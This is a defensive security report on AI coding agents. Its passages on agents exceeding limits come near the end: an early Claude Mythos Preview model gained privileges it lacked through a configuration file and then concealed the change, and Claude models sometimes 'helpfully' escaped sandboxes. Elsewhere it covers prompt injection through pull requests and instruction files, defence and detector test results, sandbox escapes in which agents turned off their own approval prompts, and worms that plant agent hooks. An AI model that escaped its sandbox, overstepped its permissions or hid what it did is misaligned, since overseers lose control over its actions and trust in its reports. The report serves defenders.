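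Isbarov and colleagues ran the most useful test of defences, because they also measured how much legitimate work each one blocked. The test used their nine pull-request attacks and five ordinary review jobs.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary jobs completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave the access token on the build server's disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
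| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted contributors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| The token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 |
| Those three measures plus the limit to trusted contributors | 0 | 3 |

The token measure is the easiest to recommend. By default, GitHub's standard step for copying a project onto the build server also saves an access token there, where the agent can read it. Setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents this. The change stopped three attacks and had no drawbacks, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses this step, with or without an AI agent. It doesn't protect other secrets, such as the AI provider's API key.

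Restricting tools stopped the attacks that needed shell commands to reach a secret, but it also blocked one legitimate job that needed the shell. It could not stop attacks on the agent's judgement, which succeed when the reviewer fails to mention something. Removing Markdown files stopped the versions of those attacks that relied on instruction files, because the agent could no longer load files such as `CLAUDE.md`. But it also hides genuine changes to documentation, and agents can load configuration in other formats that this filter would miss.

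Limiting the agent to trusted contributors stopped all nine attacks, but only because all nine came from strangers. This limit doesn't protect against a hostile file that someone has already merged, and an open-source project that depends on outside help would lose automated review for the contributions that most need it. A maintainer could instead approve each run by hand, but this protects the project only when the maintainer refuses, since an approved run carries the full risk.

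The table slightly understates the value of preventing the agent from merging code. This restriction stopped none of the attacks from reaching their original goal, but it kept a misled agent from adding the hostile code to the project by itself. A human who relied on the agent's review could still merge the code.

On a developer's machine, an obvious idea is to scan instruction files before using them. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors on 100 harmless files and 100 that contained their attack:

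| Detector | Hostile files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

Instruction files are hard to scan because they consist of instructions to an AI, which is what these detectors are designed to flag. False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the table, since most real files are harmless. If 10 files in 1,000 were hostile, PIShield would catch about 8 of them but also flag about 109 harmless ones, and few developers would keep checking its warnings for long.

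Adding security rules to the agent's own instructions takes even less effort. Zhu and colleagues found that it made the agent raise more alerts but didn't clearly reduce the number of successful attacks, often because the alert came after the code had run. They recommend that the harness stop the agent as soon as it raises an alert. This would prevent some attacks, but not those the agent misses or notices only after the secret has leaked.

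## How can a file written by an agent run outside its sandbox?

A sandbox restricts an agent's own commands, but not what other programs do with the files the agent writes. If the agent changes a file that an editor or Git treats as configuration, that program can run any command in the file with the developer's full access. Between mid-2025 and July 2026, researchers reported such problems in about a dozen coding tools. The makers fixed many of them, but Google and OpenAI treated some as minor or out of scope, because an attacker must first mislead the agent or get the developer to trust a hostile project.

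### Where the sandbox ends

Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now all have a built-in sandbox (Cornelißen, *Agenten-Sandbox*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the one in Claude Code. Commands in the sandbox can write inside the project folder but have no network access by default. Claude Code runs outside the sandbox and determines which commands to confine. The project folder has to stay writable because the agent needs to edit the project.

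Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series from the company Pillar Security, divide the boundary into three layers:

- what the agent can run
- what files it can create or change
- what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files

A file written by an agent can run outside its sandbox when a program outside the sandbox reads the file and runs the commands in it. Suppose Ana asks her agent to make the weather app easier to start. The agent works in a sandbox that blocks network access and changes outside the project folder. It adds a VS Code task that starts the preview server whenever the folder opens, which the sandbox permits because the task is stored in a project file. The next morning Ana opens the folder, which she has already trusted and allowed to run automatic tasks, and VS Code starts the server. VS Code isn't in the sandbox, so the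 server can read Ana's login keys and contact any website. If instructions on a hostile web page had led the agent to add a different command, that command would have had the same access.

Nothing in this example breaks the sandbox. The sandbox allows the edit because of the file's location, regardless of what the file does. Because Ana trusts the folder, VS Code then runs the task no matter who wrote the file.

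The command may also run well before the next morning. Cohen and colleagues note that a program on the developer's machine may pick up a file microseconds after the agent writes it, so a developer who reviews the agent's changes before committing them could be too late to stop the command.

A stronger sandbox doesn't necessarily help, because the agent and the developer's other programs still share a folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). But the virtual machine can access a folder the user has chosen, and files Claude writes there stay on the real computer, where other programs can read them. The claude.ai chat service avoids this problem because it runs Claude's code on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after the session. But code run there can't reach the user's own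 files, so the service can't replace a coding agent on the developer's machine.

### Editor features that are older than agents

In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that over six months, the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in code editors with AI agents and in the assistants that plug into them. Marzouk named the set of flaws IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing software.) Of these flaws, 24 had received CVE numbers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Several of the attacks worked on every AI editor Marzouk tested.

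Marzouk's attacks generally worked the same way: hostile text misled the model, and the agent then used a tool that needed no approval, which triggered an ordinary editor feature. Earlier attacks had mostly relied on a faulty tool or changed the agent's own configuration. Because Marzouk's attacks used long-standing editor features, a company could secure its agent thoroughly and still be exposed.

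Some of these attacks ran code through settings that hold a program's path. Others leaked data without starting any program, because a file the agent had written caused the editor to contact an outside server. Cutting off the agent's network access would not have prevented those leaks, since the editor made the connection.

Marzouk argues that the makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software" in their threat models. That is a little harsh for products based on VS Code, which has Workspace Trust. But once the developer trusts the folder, VS Code doesn't distinguish between a setting that came with the project and one the agent added later.

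According to The Hacker News, the attacks that ran code depended on the agent being able to edit files without approval. Agents could do this by default inside the project, so the developer didn't have to approve anything or even reopen the folder. Anthropic responded to the Claude Code cases with a security warning.

### An agent that could turn off its own approval prompts

The program that acts on the agent's edit can also be the agent's own harness. In 2025, GitHub Copilot could edit project files in VS Code without asking the user, and one of those files could include a setting that turned off all of Copilot's confirmation prompts. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security researcher's account, showed that hostile text could lead the agent to change this setting and then run commands without approval.

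Embrace The Red reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and fixed it in the August 2025 security updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Marzouk seems to have found it independently.

The official records could mislead a team that used only VS Code into thinking the flaw didn't affect them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), an entry in a database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as vulnerable, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a separate program from VS Code, where Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack.

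Protecting only the approval setting would not have been enough, because Embrace The Red found other project files that Copilot could edit and that could lead to running code. When developers use several agents on one project, one agent may also be able to change another's permissions or add MCP servers to its configuration. The first agent's maker may not have considered the second agent's files sensitive. In 2026, Pillar Security reported a related flaw in Cursor, where hook settings in a `.claude` folder led to commands running outside Cursor's sandbox. Cursor fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-48124, in version 3.0.0.

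Embrace The Red would prefer a person to approve every edit before the agent saves it. This would reveal changes the agent would otherwise make silently, but people may not look closely. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so approving them wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the figure suggests that a rare hostile edit would appear among many routine ones.

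### Four ways around a sandbox

Pillar Security's July 2026 series covers seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. Cohen and colleagues sort them into four patterns.

Project configuration that amounts to code is the most common category, with four of the seven findings. As in Ana's example, the agent writes a file it is allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox acts on it.

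Another pattern is a sandbox that permits everything except a list of forbidden operations. An operating system has so many ways to start a program that the list will probably miss some. Its maintainers also have to update it as the system changes.

Approving commands by name is another mistake a harness can make. Codex let a Git command run without approval because the command normally only displays information. But its options and configuration can make it write files or start other programs, so approving it by name has the same weakness as approving `npm test`.

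The remaining pattern involves background services that have more access than the agent. Pillar's example is Docker, which runs software in containers. A sandbox confines the agent's own process, but if the agent can send requests to a service outside the sandbox, that service may do things the agent can't.

| Pattern | Product | Vendor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Project configuration that can run code | Cursor (three findings) | Fixed, two of them in 3.0.0 |
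| Project configuration that can run code | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| A list of forbidden operations | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Commands approved by name | Codex | Fixed in 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Background services outside the sandbox | Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Listed as fixed, without version numbers |

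Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. That describes the four configuration findings. The other three seem closer to conventional gaps in a sandbox's rules and may need different fixes. Pillar sells a product that monitors what happens to files after an agent writes them, so it has an interest in presenting the whole series this way, but the fixes from Cursor and OpenAI support the technical findings.

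Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid security vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. For the forbidden-operations finding, it said an attacker would need social engineering (tricking a person into helping) or a user who trusted a project containing hostile instructions. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that Google gave the same reasoning for both findings. Google did not patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the news site Neowin.

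Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber had already described the configuration pattern in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, published in April 2026 by the security company Cymulate. They call it "configuration-based sandbox escape", in which code in the sandbox changes a trusted file or program location that the harness later uses outside the sandbox, often the next time the harness starts. They reported cases to three companies. Anthropic fixed its case, CVE-2026-25725, in Claude Code 2.1.2, sixteen days after the report. Google had not announced a fix or a decision on Gemini CLI after 90 days. OpenAI closed the Codex report without a fix.

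### Settings that outlast the project

If the developer deletes a project's folder, the editor can no longer read the commands in that project's configuration. User-level configuration is more durable because it is stored in the developer's home folder and applies to every project.

Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes how a hostile project that the user had trusted could add a command to Antigravity's user-level configuration. The command then ran every time Antigravity started, even if the user didn't open a project. Distrusting other folders didn't stop it, because Antigravity read this configuration before asking whether the user trusted a folder.

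The command also survived a complete removal and reinstallation of Antigravity, so a developer who deleted the project and reinstalled the editor would still have had the problem. Programs often leave a user's settings behind when they are uninstalled, to save the user from setting them up again later, and a hostile entry can survive in the same way. In Mindgard's test, the user had to find and delete the configuration file by hand.

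Refusing to trust the project was not a very practical defence. Antigravity's agent never finished loading in an untrusted folder, so users had to grant trust to use the product's main feature. The trust prompt warned that the agent might leak or destroy data, but not that a project could leave behind a command that ran at every launch. The strictest approval settings didn't prevent a project from doing so, and neither did the setting meant to block the agent's access to files outside the project.

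Mindgard reported the flaw on 19 November 2025, the day after Antigravity's release. Google closed the report two days later, saying that the behaviour was intended and that it already knew about it, but reopened the report the same day after Mindgard objected. On 25 November, Google passed the report to the product team to decide whether the flaw needed a fix. Mindgard's account, last updated in December 2025, doesn't mention a fix.

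Google and Mindgard disagreed partly about what counts as prompt injection. Google kept a public list of known problems in Antigravity, including code execution through injected instructions, and excluded them from its bounty programme. On the day Mindgard published its finding, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Google was working to fix the listed problems (Willison, 2025). Mindgard argued that its finding was different because the agent was following the project's rules file, as Google had designed it to do. It also pointed out that Google's list did not cover changes that survived reinstallation.

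Mindgard is right that the lasting effect deserved separate attention. Even if Google could not yet stop projects from misleading the agent, it could have tried to stop the agent from changing configuration that affected every later session.

Anthropic expects persistence to become a bigger problem as agents keep more information between sessions, for example in saved memories, `CLAUDE.md` files and the working folders of scheduled agents. Hostile text in any of these would enter the model's context again each time the agent started. The model might refuse to follow it, but the attacker would get another attempt in every session.

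### Does it matter that the agent has to be misled first?

OpenAI relied on this objection more heavily than Google did. When it closed the Codex report from Kalendarov and colleagues as "informational", it said that prompt injection was out of scope and that configuration changes needed the user's approval. The researchers replied that injection was only the means of delivery, and that the flaw was that a tool in the sandbox could change Codex's own security settings. They also said that no approval prompt appeared in a new project's default state. OpenAI had not responded by the time they published.

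The objection is fairly convincing when a project is hostile from the start and the developer trusts it. In many tools, such a project can include a hook or automatic task that runs once the developer accepts the trust prompt, so a sandbox escape gives the project's author little they didn't already have.

It is much weaker when the project itself is benign and the hostile text arrives later, perhaps in a bug report or on a web page. The developer was then right to trust the folder, and a careful review of its configuration would have found nothing wrong. If the agent follows the hostile text, the sandbox is supposed to contain the damage.

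Such attacks may rarely succeed against the best models. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. The single-attempt rate is reassuring for one developer who encounters one hostile page, but it would mean about five successes if a large company's agents encountered hostile text 5,000 times. The benchmark also doesn't settle how agents respond to project instruction files, since attacks through those files succeeded much more often in several experiments with other models.

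Google's reference to social engineering also suggests more protection than there may be. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a normal work request but included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Once the employee gave it to Claude Code, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This differs from indirect injection because the user supplied the prompt, so the model had less reason to be suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would reliably prevent such a leak.

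A speaker quoted by Fortune (2025) said that no model provider had solved prompt injection, and Anthropic likewise says that defences in the model will never be completely effective. Sandboxes exist largely for this reason, and one that works only while the model behaves well adds little protection. A flaw that requires a successful injection can reasonably be rated as less likely to cause harm, but it should still be treated as in scope. Google's lower severity rating is therefore easier to defend than OpenAI's decision to close the Codex report.

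Neither Google nor OpenAI has applied the objection consistently. CyberScoop describes an earlier Pillar finding in Antigravity that also began with prompt injection. Google patched it in less than two months and paid a bounty. OpenAI paid a bounty for the Codex finding in Pillar's July series and rated it high severity.

This can also happen without an attacker. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. An agent could also write a startup command because it seems useful and accidentally cause it to run outside the sandbox.

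Companies can reduce the danger without first solving prompt injection. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend that a harness protect its own configuration folder from every tool in the sandbox, even if the folder doesn't exist yet. Harnesses can also protect other programs' files. An example in *Permissions*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, keeps the `.devcontainer` folder read-only while the agent edits the rest of the project.

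## How have attackers used these files to spread and persist?

Attackers have used automatic editor tasks against developers since late 2025, and agent hooks since April 2026. A North Korean campaign used the tasks first, and some of its targets had received fake job offers from the attackers. Criminals then built both techniques into a series of worms, programs that spread by themselves from one victim to the next. The worms mostly arrived in npm packages, but they left commands in project settings that kept running after the developer deleted the package. Some worms also monitored the access tokens they had stolen, which are long passwords that programs use to log in to services. Cancelling a stolen token before disconnecting the infected computer can therefore make things worse.

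### Fake job interviews

In the Contagious Interview campaign, attackers pose as recruiters and ask a developer to work on a project as a coding test. The project's `.vscode/tasks.json` file contains a task that starts when the folder opens, so VS Code runs the attackers' command once the developer trusts the folder. The trust prompt gives little protection because the developer needs to work on the project to get the job and probably believes they know who wrote it.

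OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files* treats Contagious Interview as part of a larger campaign, PolinRider, which it attributes to a North Korea-aligned group. The attackers mainly hid their code in JavaScript configuration files that build tools run, and kept the automatic task as a backup. Researchers have found the campaign in more than 1,900 public repositories, but that figure doesn't show how many developers opened one.

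For cleanup, OpenSourceMalware advises teams to search all their repositories for tasks that run automatically when a folder is opened and that nobody on the team wrote. This is better than searching for one group's files, because other attackers can use the same feature. OpenSourceMalware also recommends having "workspace trust off by default" in VS Code, which presumably means leaving new folders untrusted. Turning off the Workspace Trust feature itself would have the opposite effect, because VS Code would then treat every folder as trusted.

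### Mini Shai-Hulud

On 29 April 2026, attackers published malicious versions of four npm packages for SAP's business software. Several security companies attribute them to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The attackers published one package with a stolen npm token. For the other three, they exploited a publishing rule that let npm accept new versions from anywhere in an approved GitHub repository, not just from its protected release process.

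An install script started the malware, which stole the developer's credentials. It then added a VS Code task and a Claude Code session-start hook to every repository it could reach through the victim's GitHub account, in up to fifty branches (separate lines of versions, often used for unfinished work) per repository. OpenSourceMalware says the worm spread to more than 1,000 repositories in this first wave. That count may include public repositories the worm created to hold stolen credentials.

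OpenSourceMalware calls the editor task a direct copy of the North Korean technique, which the security company ThreatLocker had described publicly two months earlier. Copying is plausible but hard to prove, since VS Code's documentation describes the setting and anyone could have thought of misusing it. The agent hook was new, and it affected developers who opened an infected project in Claude Code without using VS Code.

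A larger wave followed on 19 May. According to Carlsen-Phelan, in *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, attackers took over one maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions of about 323 packages, many from the AntV collection of charting tools. VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* gives a higher number because it counts versions, and one package can have several malicious versions.

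Carlsen-Phelan credits this wave with adding Claude Code and VS Code to the worm's targets, but the April packages already targeted both. More importantly, the malware now searched the developer's computer for other projects and added the same hook and task to them, so one infected package in one project could affect every project on the machine. The malware also installed background services in the home folder.

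In the May wave, attackers could also bypass blocked install scripts. Some infected packages listed an optional dependency that came directly from a Git repository, and npm ran that dependency's `prepare` script even if the user had blocked `preinstall` scripts. npm 12 now blocks this method by default.

Security companies published lists of affected packages within hours. Carlsen-Phelan advises developers who are cleaning up to look for unfamiliar hooks and tasks in every repository, and for package versions published between 11 and 19 May. Judging by the start date, related malicious releases seem to have begun about a week before the main wave.

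### Miasma

TeamPCP released the worm's source code in May, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, so later attacks could be the work of other people. On 1 June, researchers disclosed a modified version called Miasma in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. Microsoft (2026) reports that Miasma ran from an install script and used stolen accounts to republish other packages belonging to the same maintainer. It attached forged provenance data to them, so data about where a package was built wasn't reliable evidence that the package was safe.

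Two days later, a new wave used a `binding.gyp` file instead of an install script to start the malware. VPNCentral's *binding.gyp npm Supply Chain Attack Hit Dozens of Packages Across Maintainer Accounts* cites StepSecurity's count of 57 affected packages and more than 286 versions.

On 5 June, Miasma reached a Microsoft repository, `Azure/durabletask`, without going through a package. StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects automated builds, found that someone had used a contributor's account to add a malicious commit. The commit message described a code change, but StepSecurity found five new files and no changes to the source code. The commit was dated March 2020. Git accepts any date the author supplies, so an investigator can't rely on it to tell when a file arrived.

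Four of the five files were there to start the fifth, a program. Claude Code and Gemini CLI would run it from a session-start hook, and VS Code would run it from an automatic task. For Cursor, the attackers wrote a rules file that instructed the agent to run the program as a required setup step. The hooks and the task would start the program directly, so only the Cursor version depended on the model following an instruction.

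Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. OpenSourceMalware lists 49 in Microsoft's Azure organisation, 13 in Azure-Samples, 10 in microsoft and one in MicrosoftDocs. It infers from the speed that an automated system disabled them. Visitors saw a notice that GitHub staff had disabled the repository for violating the terms of service.

GitHub took 73 repositories offline. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* treats all of them as compromised, but StepSecurity's analysis concerns one malicious commit in one repository. Microsoft said in a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and had restored them all after review. It also said it had notified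 "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded something from them.

The shutdown also broke other companies' automated builds, because one disabled repository held a tool that those builds download each time they deploy software to Azure. A Microsoft employee first suggested a policy violation and twelve minutes later blamed "an internal management issue". Neither explanation would have helped customers decide whether they were at risk.

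OpenSourceMalware warned at the time that the link to Miasma was circumstantial, because it had not seen the repositories' contents. StepSecurity had examined the commit and attributed it to the Miasma campaign. SafeDep traced a commit in an unrelated project to Miasma, and that commit started a program with the same name in the same folder, which gives the attribution some support. A copycat could also have reused those details, so the evidence that the software was the same is stronger than the evidence that the attackers were.

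SafeDep had counted 121 repositories affected by the campaign by 6 June. Across these repositories, the attackers used seven kinds of configuration file: those for the four agents and editors, plus those for npm, Composer and Bundler.

The attack on Microsoft followed an incomplete cleanup of an earlier one. On 19 May, attackers had used the same contributor's credentials to publish three malicious versions of the durabletask package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The packages were gone within hours, but the attackers could still use the account 17 days later. TechRadar reports an allegation that nobody had changed the stolen credentials.

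### ChainDrop

On 4 August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a JavaScript library for storing simple data. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026) says they started at 9:00 UTC by adding startup commands to the keyv repository and published an infected version of the package shortly afterwards. Likhith (2026), writing for StepSecurity, reports that the worm infected 444 packages in under four hours.

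Fogel (2026), in *ChainDrop*, describes three triggers for the same malware: a Claude Code hook that runs at the start of a session, a VS Code task that runs when the folder is opened, and an npm install script. The first two could have infected people who only wanted to look at the code, such as a developer who heard about the attack and cloned the repository to investigate. Fogel adds that opening a repository doesn't always run the malware, since this depends on the tool, its version and whether the user has trusted the folder.

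npm 12 had come out the month before. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, says to treat any environment that installed keyv 6.0.0 with install scripts enabled as fully compromised. A project that used npm 12 and had not approved keyv's scripts should therefore have avoided that route. But npm has no control over what Claude Code or VS Code runs, so the new default did nothing about the hook and the task.

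The published counts differ:

| Source | Packages | Versions | Normal downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likhith, 4 August, 18:10 UTC | 444 | 2,212 | Over 450 million a week |
| HOL | Over 434 | 1,381 | 2 billion a month |
| Integrity360 | 452 | 2,251 | About 2 billion a month |
| CSA Singapore, 6 August | Not given | Over 1,300 | 2 billion a month |
| Elastic Security Labs | Over 400 | Not given | Over 1.3 billion a month |

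The package counts are close, and small differences are expected while a worm is still spreading. The download figures mostly agree, since 450 million a week is about 1.9 billion a month. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* gives a lower figure because it covers only packages the keyv maintainer could publish.

The version counts are harder to reconcile. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* and CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) both give between 1,300 and 1,400, while Likhith and Integrity360 give more than 2,200. Publication dates can't fully explain the difference, because CSA Singapore published its lower count two days after Likhith's, though it may have repeated an earlier count. The package count is safer to quote.

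### How many people did the worms infect?

Nobody has published a good estimate of how far the attack spread. The figure of 2 billion monthly downloads indicates how far it could have spread, but it counts downloads of every version of these packages by people and automated systems in a normal month. The infected versions came out within a few hours, and many projects would not have picked them up. For example, the infected version of keyv was 6.0.0, and npm doesn't normally upgrade a project from version 5 of a package to version 6 automatically.

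The clearest victims are the organisations whose own packages the worm republished, because it needed access to their publishing accounts to do so. Likhith counts more than a dozen of them. Integrity360 lists Deliveroo, Ornikar, OneReach, Picsart, Qlik and ServiceTitan as affected, but that could mean anything from one infected package to a serious theft of data.

None of these figures separates computers infected through an agent hook or editor task from those infected through an install script, so it is unknown how often the hooks worked. Attackers evidently consider the hooks worth planting, since they kept them from one worm to the next and extended them to more agents.

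### Why removing the package isn't enough

Suppose Ana installs an infected version of a charting package for the weather app. The malware adds a Claude Code hook to the app and to two other projects on her computer, and pushes the same change to the team's repository on GitHub. That evening she reads about the attack, deletes the package and installs a clean version. When she starts an agent session the next morning, the hook runs the malware again. Claude Code doesn't ask her before running the hook because she trusted the folder months ago.

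A new colleague who clones the app would see a trust prompt, but people who already work on the project get less warning, and the change may seem to come from someone they know. Fogel makes a similar point about companies' internal repositories, where a worm with stolen credentials can make changes under a colleague's name.

The infection can remain in several places after the package is gone:

| What remains | What starts the malware again |
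|---|---|
| A hook or task in the project's current files | Opening the folder or starting an agent session |
| The same files in another branch or an old release | Switching to that version and then opening it |
| Hooks or tasks in other projects on the computer | Opening any of those projects |
| Infected files in the repository on GitHub | A colleague downloading the latest changes and opening the project |
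| Background services in the home folder | Logging in or restarting the computer |
| Stolen tokens | Nothing on the computer; the attackers can infect the repository again |

Malicious files in old releases are easy to overlook. Fogel found the hook and the task in release 6.0.0 of keyv's repository, so correcting only the newest files would leave both available to anyone who switched to that release. With Mini Shai-Hulud, a team might have to check fifty branches in each repository.

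### A safe order for cleaning up

Revoking a stolen credential can be the wrong first step in responding to these worms. Fogel reports that ChainDrop installs a service that monitors a stolen GitHub token and may react when someone revokes it. SANS Internet Storm Center describes this as "a switch that turns your remediation reflex into the trigger". Microsoft found a related trap in Miasma, which plants a decoy token and tries to delete everything in the user's home folder if it detects that someone has interacted with the token.

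SANS Internet Storm Center therefore advises isolating the computer before revoking anything, and cleaning it before touching any token. Combined with the other published advice, this gives the following order:

1. **Disconnect the computer** from every network, along with any other computer that may be infected. Don't open the affected projects in an editor or agent to look at them.
2. **Remove the malware's background services and running programs**, or erase the computer and rebuild it. Mini Shai-Hulud's services include `gh-token-monitor` and `kitty-monitor`.
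3. **Revoke and replace every credential** the computer could reach, using a different computer that is known to be clean. This includes tokens for npm, GitHub and cloud services, as well as login keys.
4. **Clean the repositories**, including all branches, old releases and other projects from the same computer. Look for unfamiliar public repositories in the victim's GitHub account too, because the worms used these to hold stolen credentials.
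5. **Reinstall packages** in versions known to be safe, and tell colleagues which copies of the project to discard.

Replacing credentials before cleaning the repositories keeps the attackers from adding the files again. The new credentials should never go on a computer that might still be infected.

Rebuilding is the safer choice in step 2. Fogel warns that a computer may be infected even if it shows none of the published signs, and the worms changed between waves. For a developer whose work is already on GitHub, rebuilding might take a day.

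The main objection to this order is that it gives the thieves more time to use the tokens. Carlsen-Phelan notes that the May worm tested stolen npm tokens immediately, and advises assuming that attackers have already used them. Disconnecting a computer takes a minute, but cleaning it can take hours. If attackers are actively publishing packages with a stolen token, a team could reasonably depart from the SANS Internet Storm Center's order. It could switch off the infected computer so that the malware can't react, revoke the token from another computer, and rebuild the infected one before using it again.

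Some published checklists could lead people to revoke stolen tokens too early. Carlsen-Phelan's list puts replacing credentials second and checking for background services last, even though the same article describes a service that continuously checks stolen tokens. Someone who followed the list in order would revoke the tokens while that service was still running.

### When attackers changed the tool instead

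In an attack on Cursor users on 29 October 2026, attackers placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor users get extensions. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, an advisory from the security company Phorion, explains that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The user didn't have to start a conversation with Claude or do anything else. Searching project files would not have found the malicious code, because it was in the extension.

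The malware tried to give the attackers lasting remote access to the computer. It put its startup commands outside the extension's folder so that they would keep running after the user uninstalled the extension. Similarly, deleting the package did not remove the worm infections.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company it used for training and running models. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attackers used it to copy records of coding-agent sessions. A few of those records contained login credentials that nobody had removed. The attackers used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, where they found another credential that let them replace the extension.

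In an early report, *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), OpenSourceMalware said that the malicious version had been published on Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions, but conceded that it had not established where its copy came from. Cursor later found that Open VSX never had the malware and that the attackers changed only Cursor's stored copies. Cursor's account is more likely to be right because it came after two weeks of investigation and places part of the fault with Cursor's own systems, which the company had no reason to invent.

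Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October named only version 2.1.313 as affected, but the Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, as updated on 30 October, also lists 2.1.312. Anyone who checked only for 2.1.313 could have missed an infection.

Cursor first said that at most 5,000 users "were affected", but its November account says that at most 5,000 "potentially received" the malicious extension, which was available for about 11 hours. The later wording is more accurate, because the number is an upper limit on exposure. Remote access would also have failed on most of the computers that did receive the extension because, according to Cursor, the malware contained errors and usually lacked the administrator rights it needed. Hall found one of those errors in the Mac code, but warns that a Mac whose owner had already allowed remote logins would still have been open to the attackers.

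Cursor removed the extension, rebuilt the marketplace and had the attackers' server taken offline. Its cleanup instructions follow the same safe order: isolate the computer, remove what the malware left behind, consider rebuilding the computer, and then replace credentials from a trusted system. Cursor's quick check searches for the label of a login key the attackers added. Hall recommends also checking the key's fingerprint, which is more reliable because a label is only text.

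Trust prompts and hook reviews could not have prevented this attack, because the malicious code was in a program the user had chosen to install. To stop it, the editor would have had to compare the extension it downloaded with the one Anthropic released, much as agents now have to compare a plugin with its pinned version after Plugin4Shell.

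## Have agents used configuration to act covertly on their own?

An agent has done so in at least one published case. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model changed a configuration file to gain access it wasn't supposed to have, then covered up the change. The model was trying to finish its user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal. In June, the company described a very similar change by a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which told the user about it.

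### Four explanations for the same changed file

Someone who finds an unexpected entry in a settings file can't tell from the entry alone why an agent wrote it.

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The task required the change | The user's request or approval covers it, and the agent had permission to make it |
| An attacker induced it | The agent had read hostile instructions, and the change does what they asked |
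| The agent overreached to finish its task | The agent met an obstacle, such as a missing permission, and got round it without asking |
| The agent tried to conceal what it did | The agent removed or disguised evidence, or misled the user |

The last explanation usually accompanies one of the others, since an agent that hides a change had some other reason for making it. To rule out an attacker, an investigator needs to see what the agent read before the change. A record of which program edited the file isn't enough, because the agent made the edit in all four cases.

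An agent that removes its temporary configuration changes may be cleaning up carefully or hiding what it did. What it told its user is better evidence of whether it acted covertly.

The explanation also affects what to do next. If an attacker was involved, the hostile text may still be in the project for the next agent to read. If the agent hid one change, its reports on its other work are in doubt too.

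### The change that an early Mythos Preview hid

Anthropic's *system card* for Mythos Preview, its published report on the new model's abilities and risks, describes an internal Claude Code session in which the model needed to edit some files but lacked permission. After a long search for a workaround, the model added code to a configuration file that would run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the trace. Anthropic mentions no hostile text or instruction to misbehave, so the model seems to have overstepped its permissions and hidden this on its own initiative.

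The evidence for concealment varies in strength. The model called its own plan "sneaky", but it also left a comment saying the clean-up was meant to keep later comparisons of the file tidy, an innocent reason that Anthropic concedes is technically plausible. Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity during the clean-up and found active patterns that they associate with concealment and strategic manipulation. The output of a tool that translates such activity into words described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

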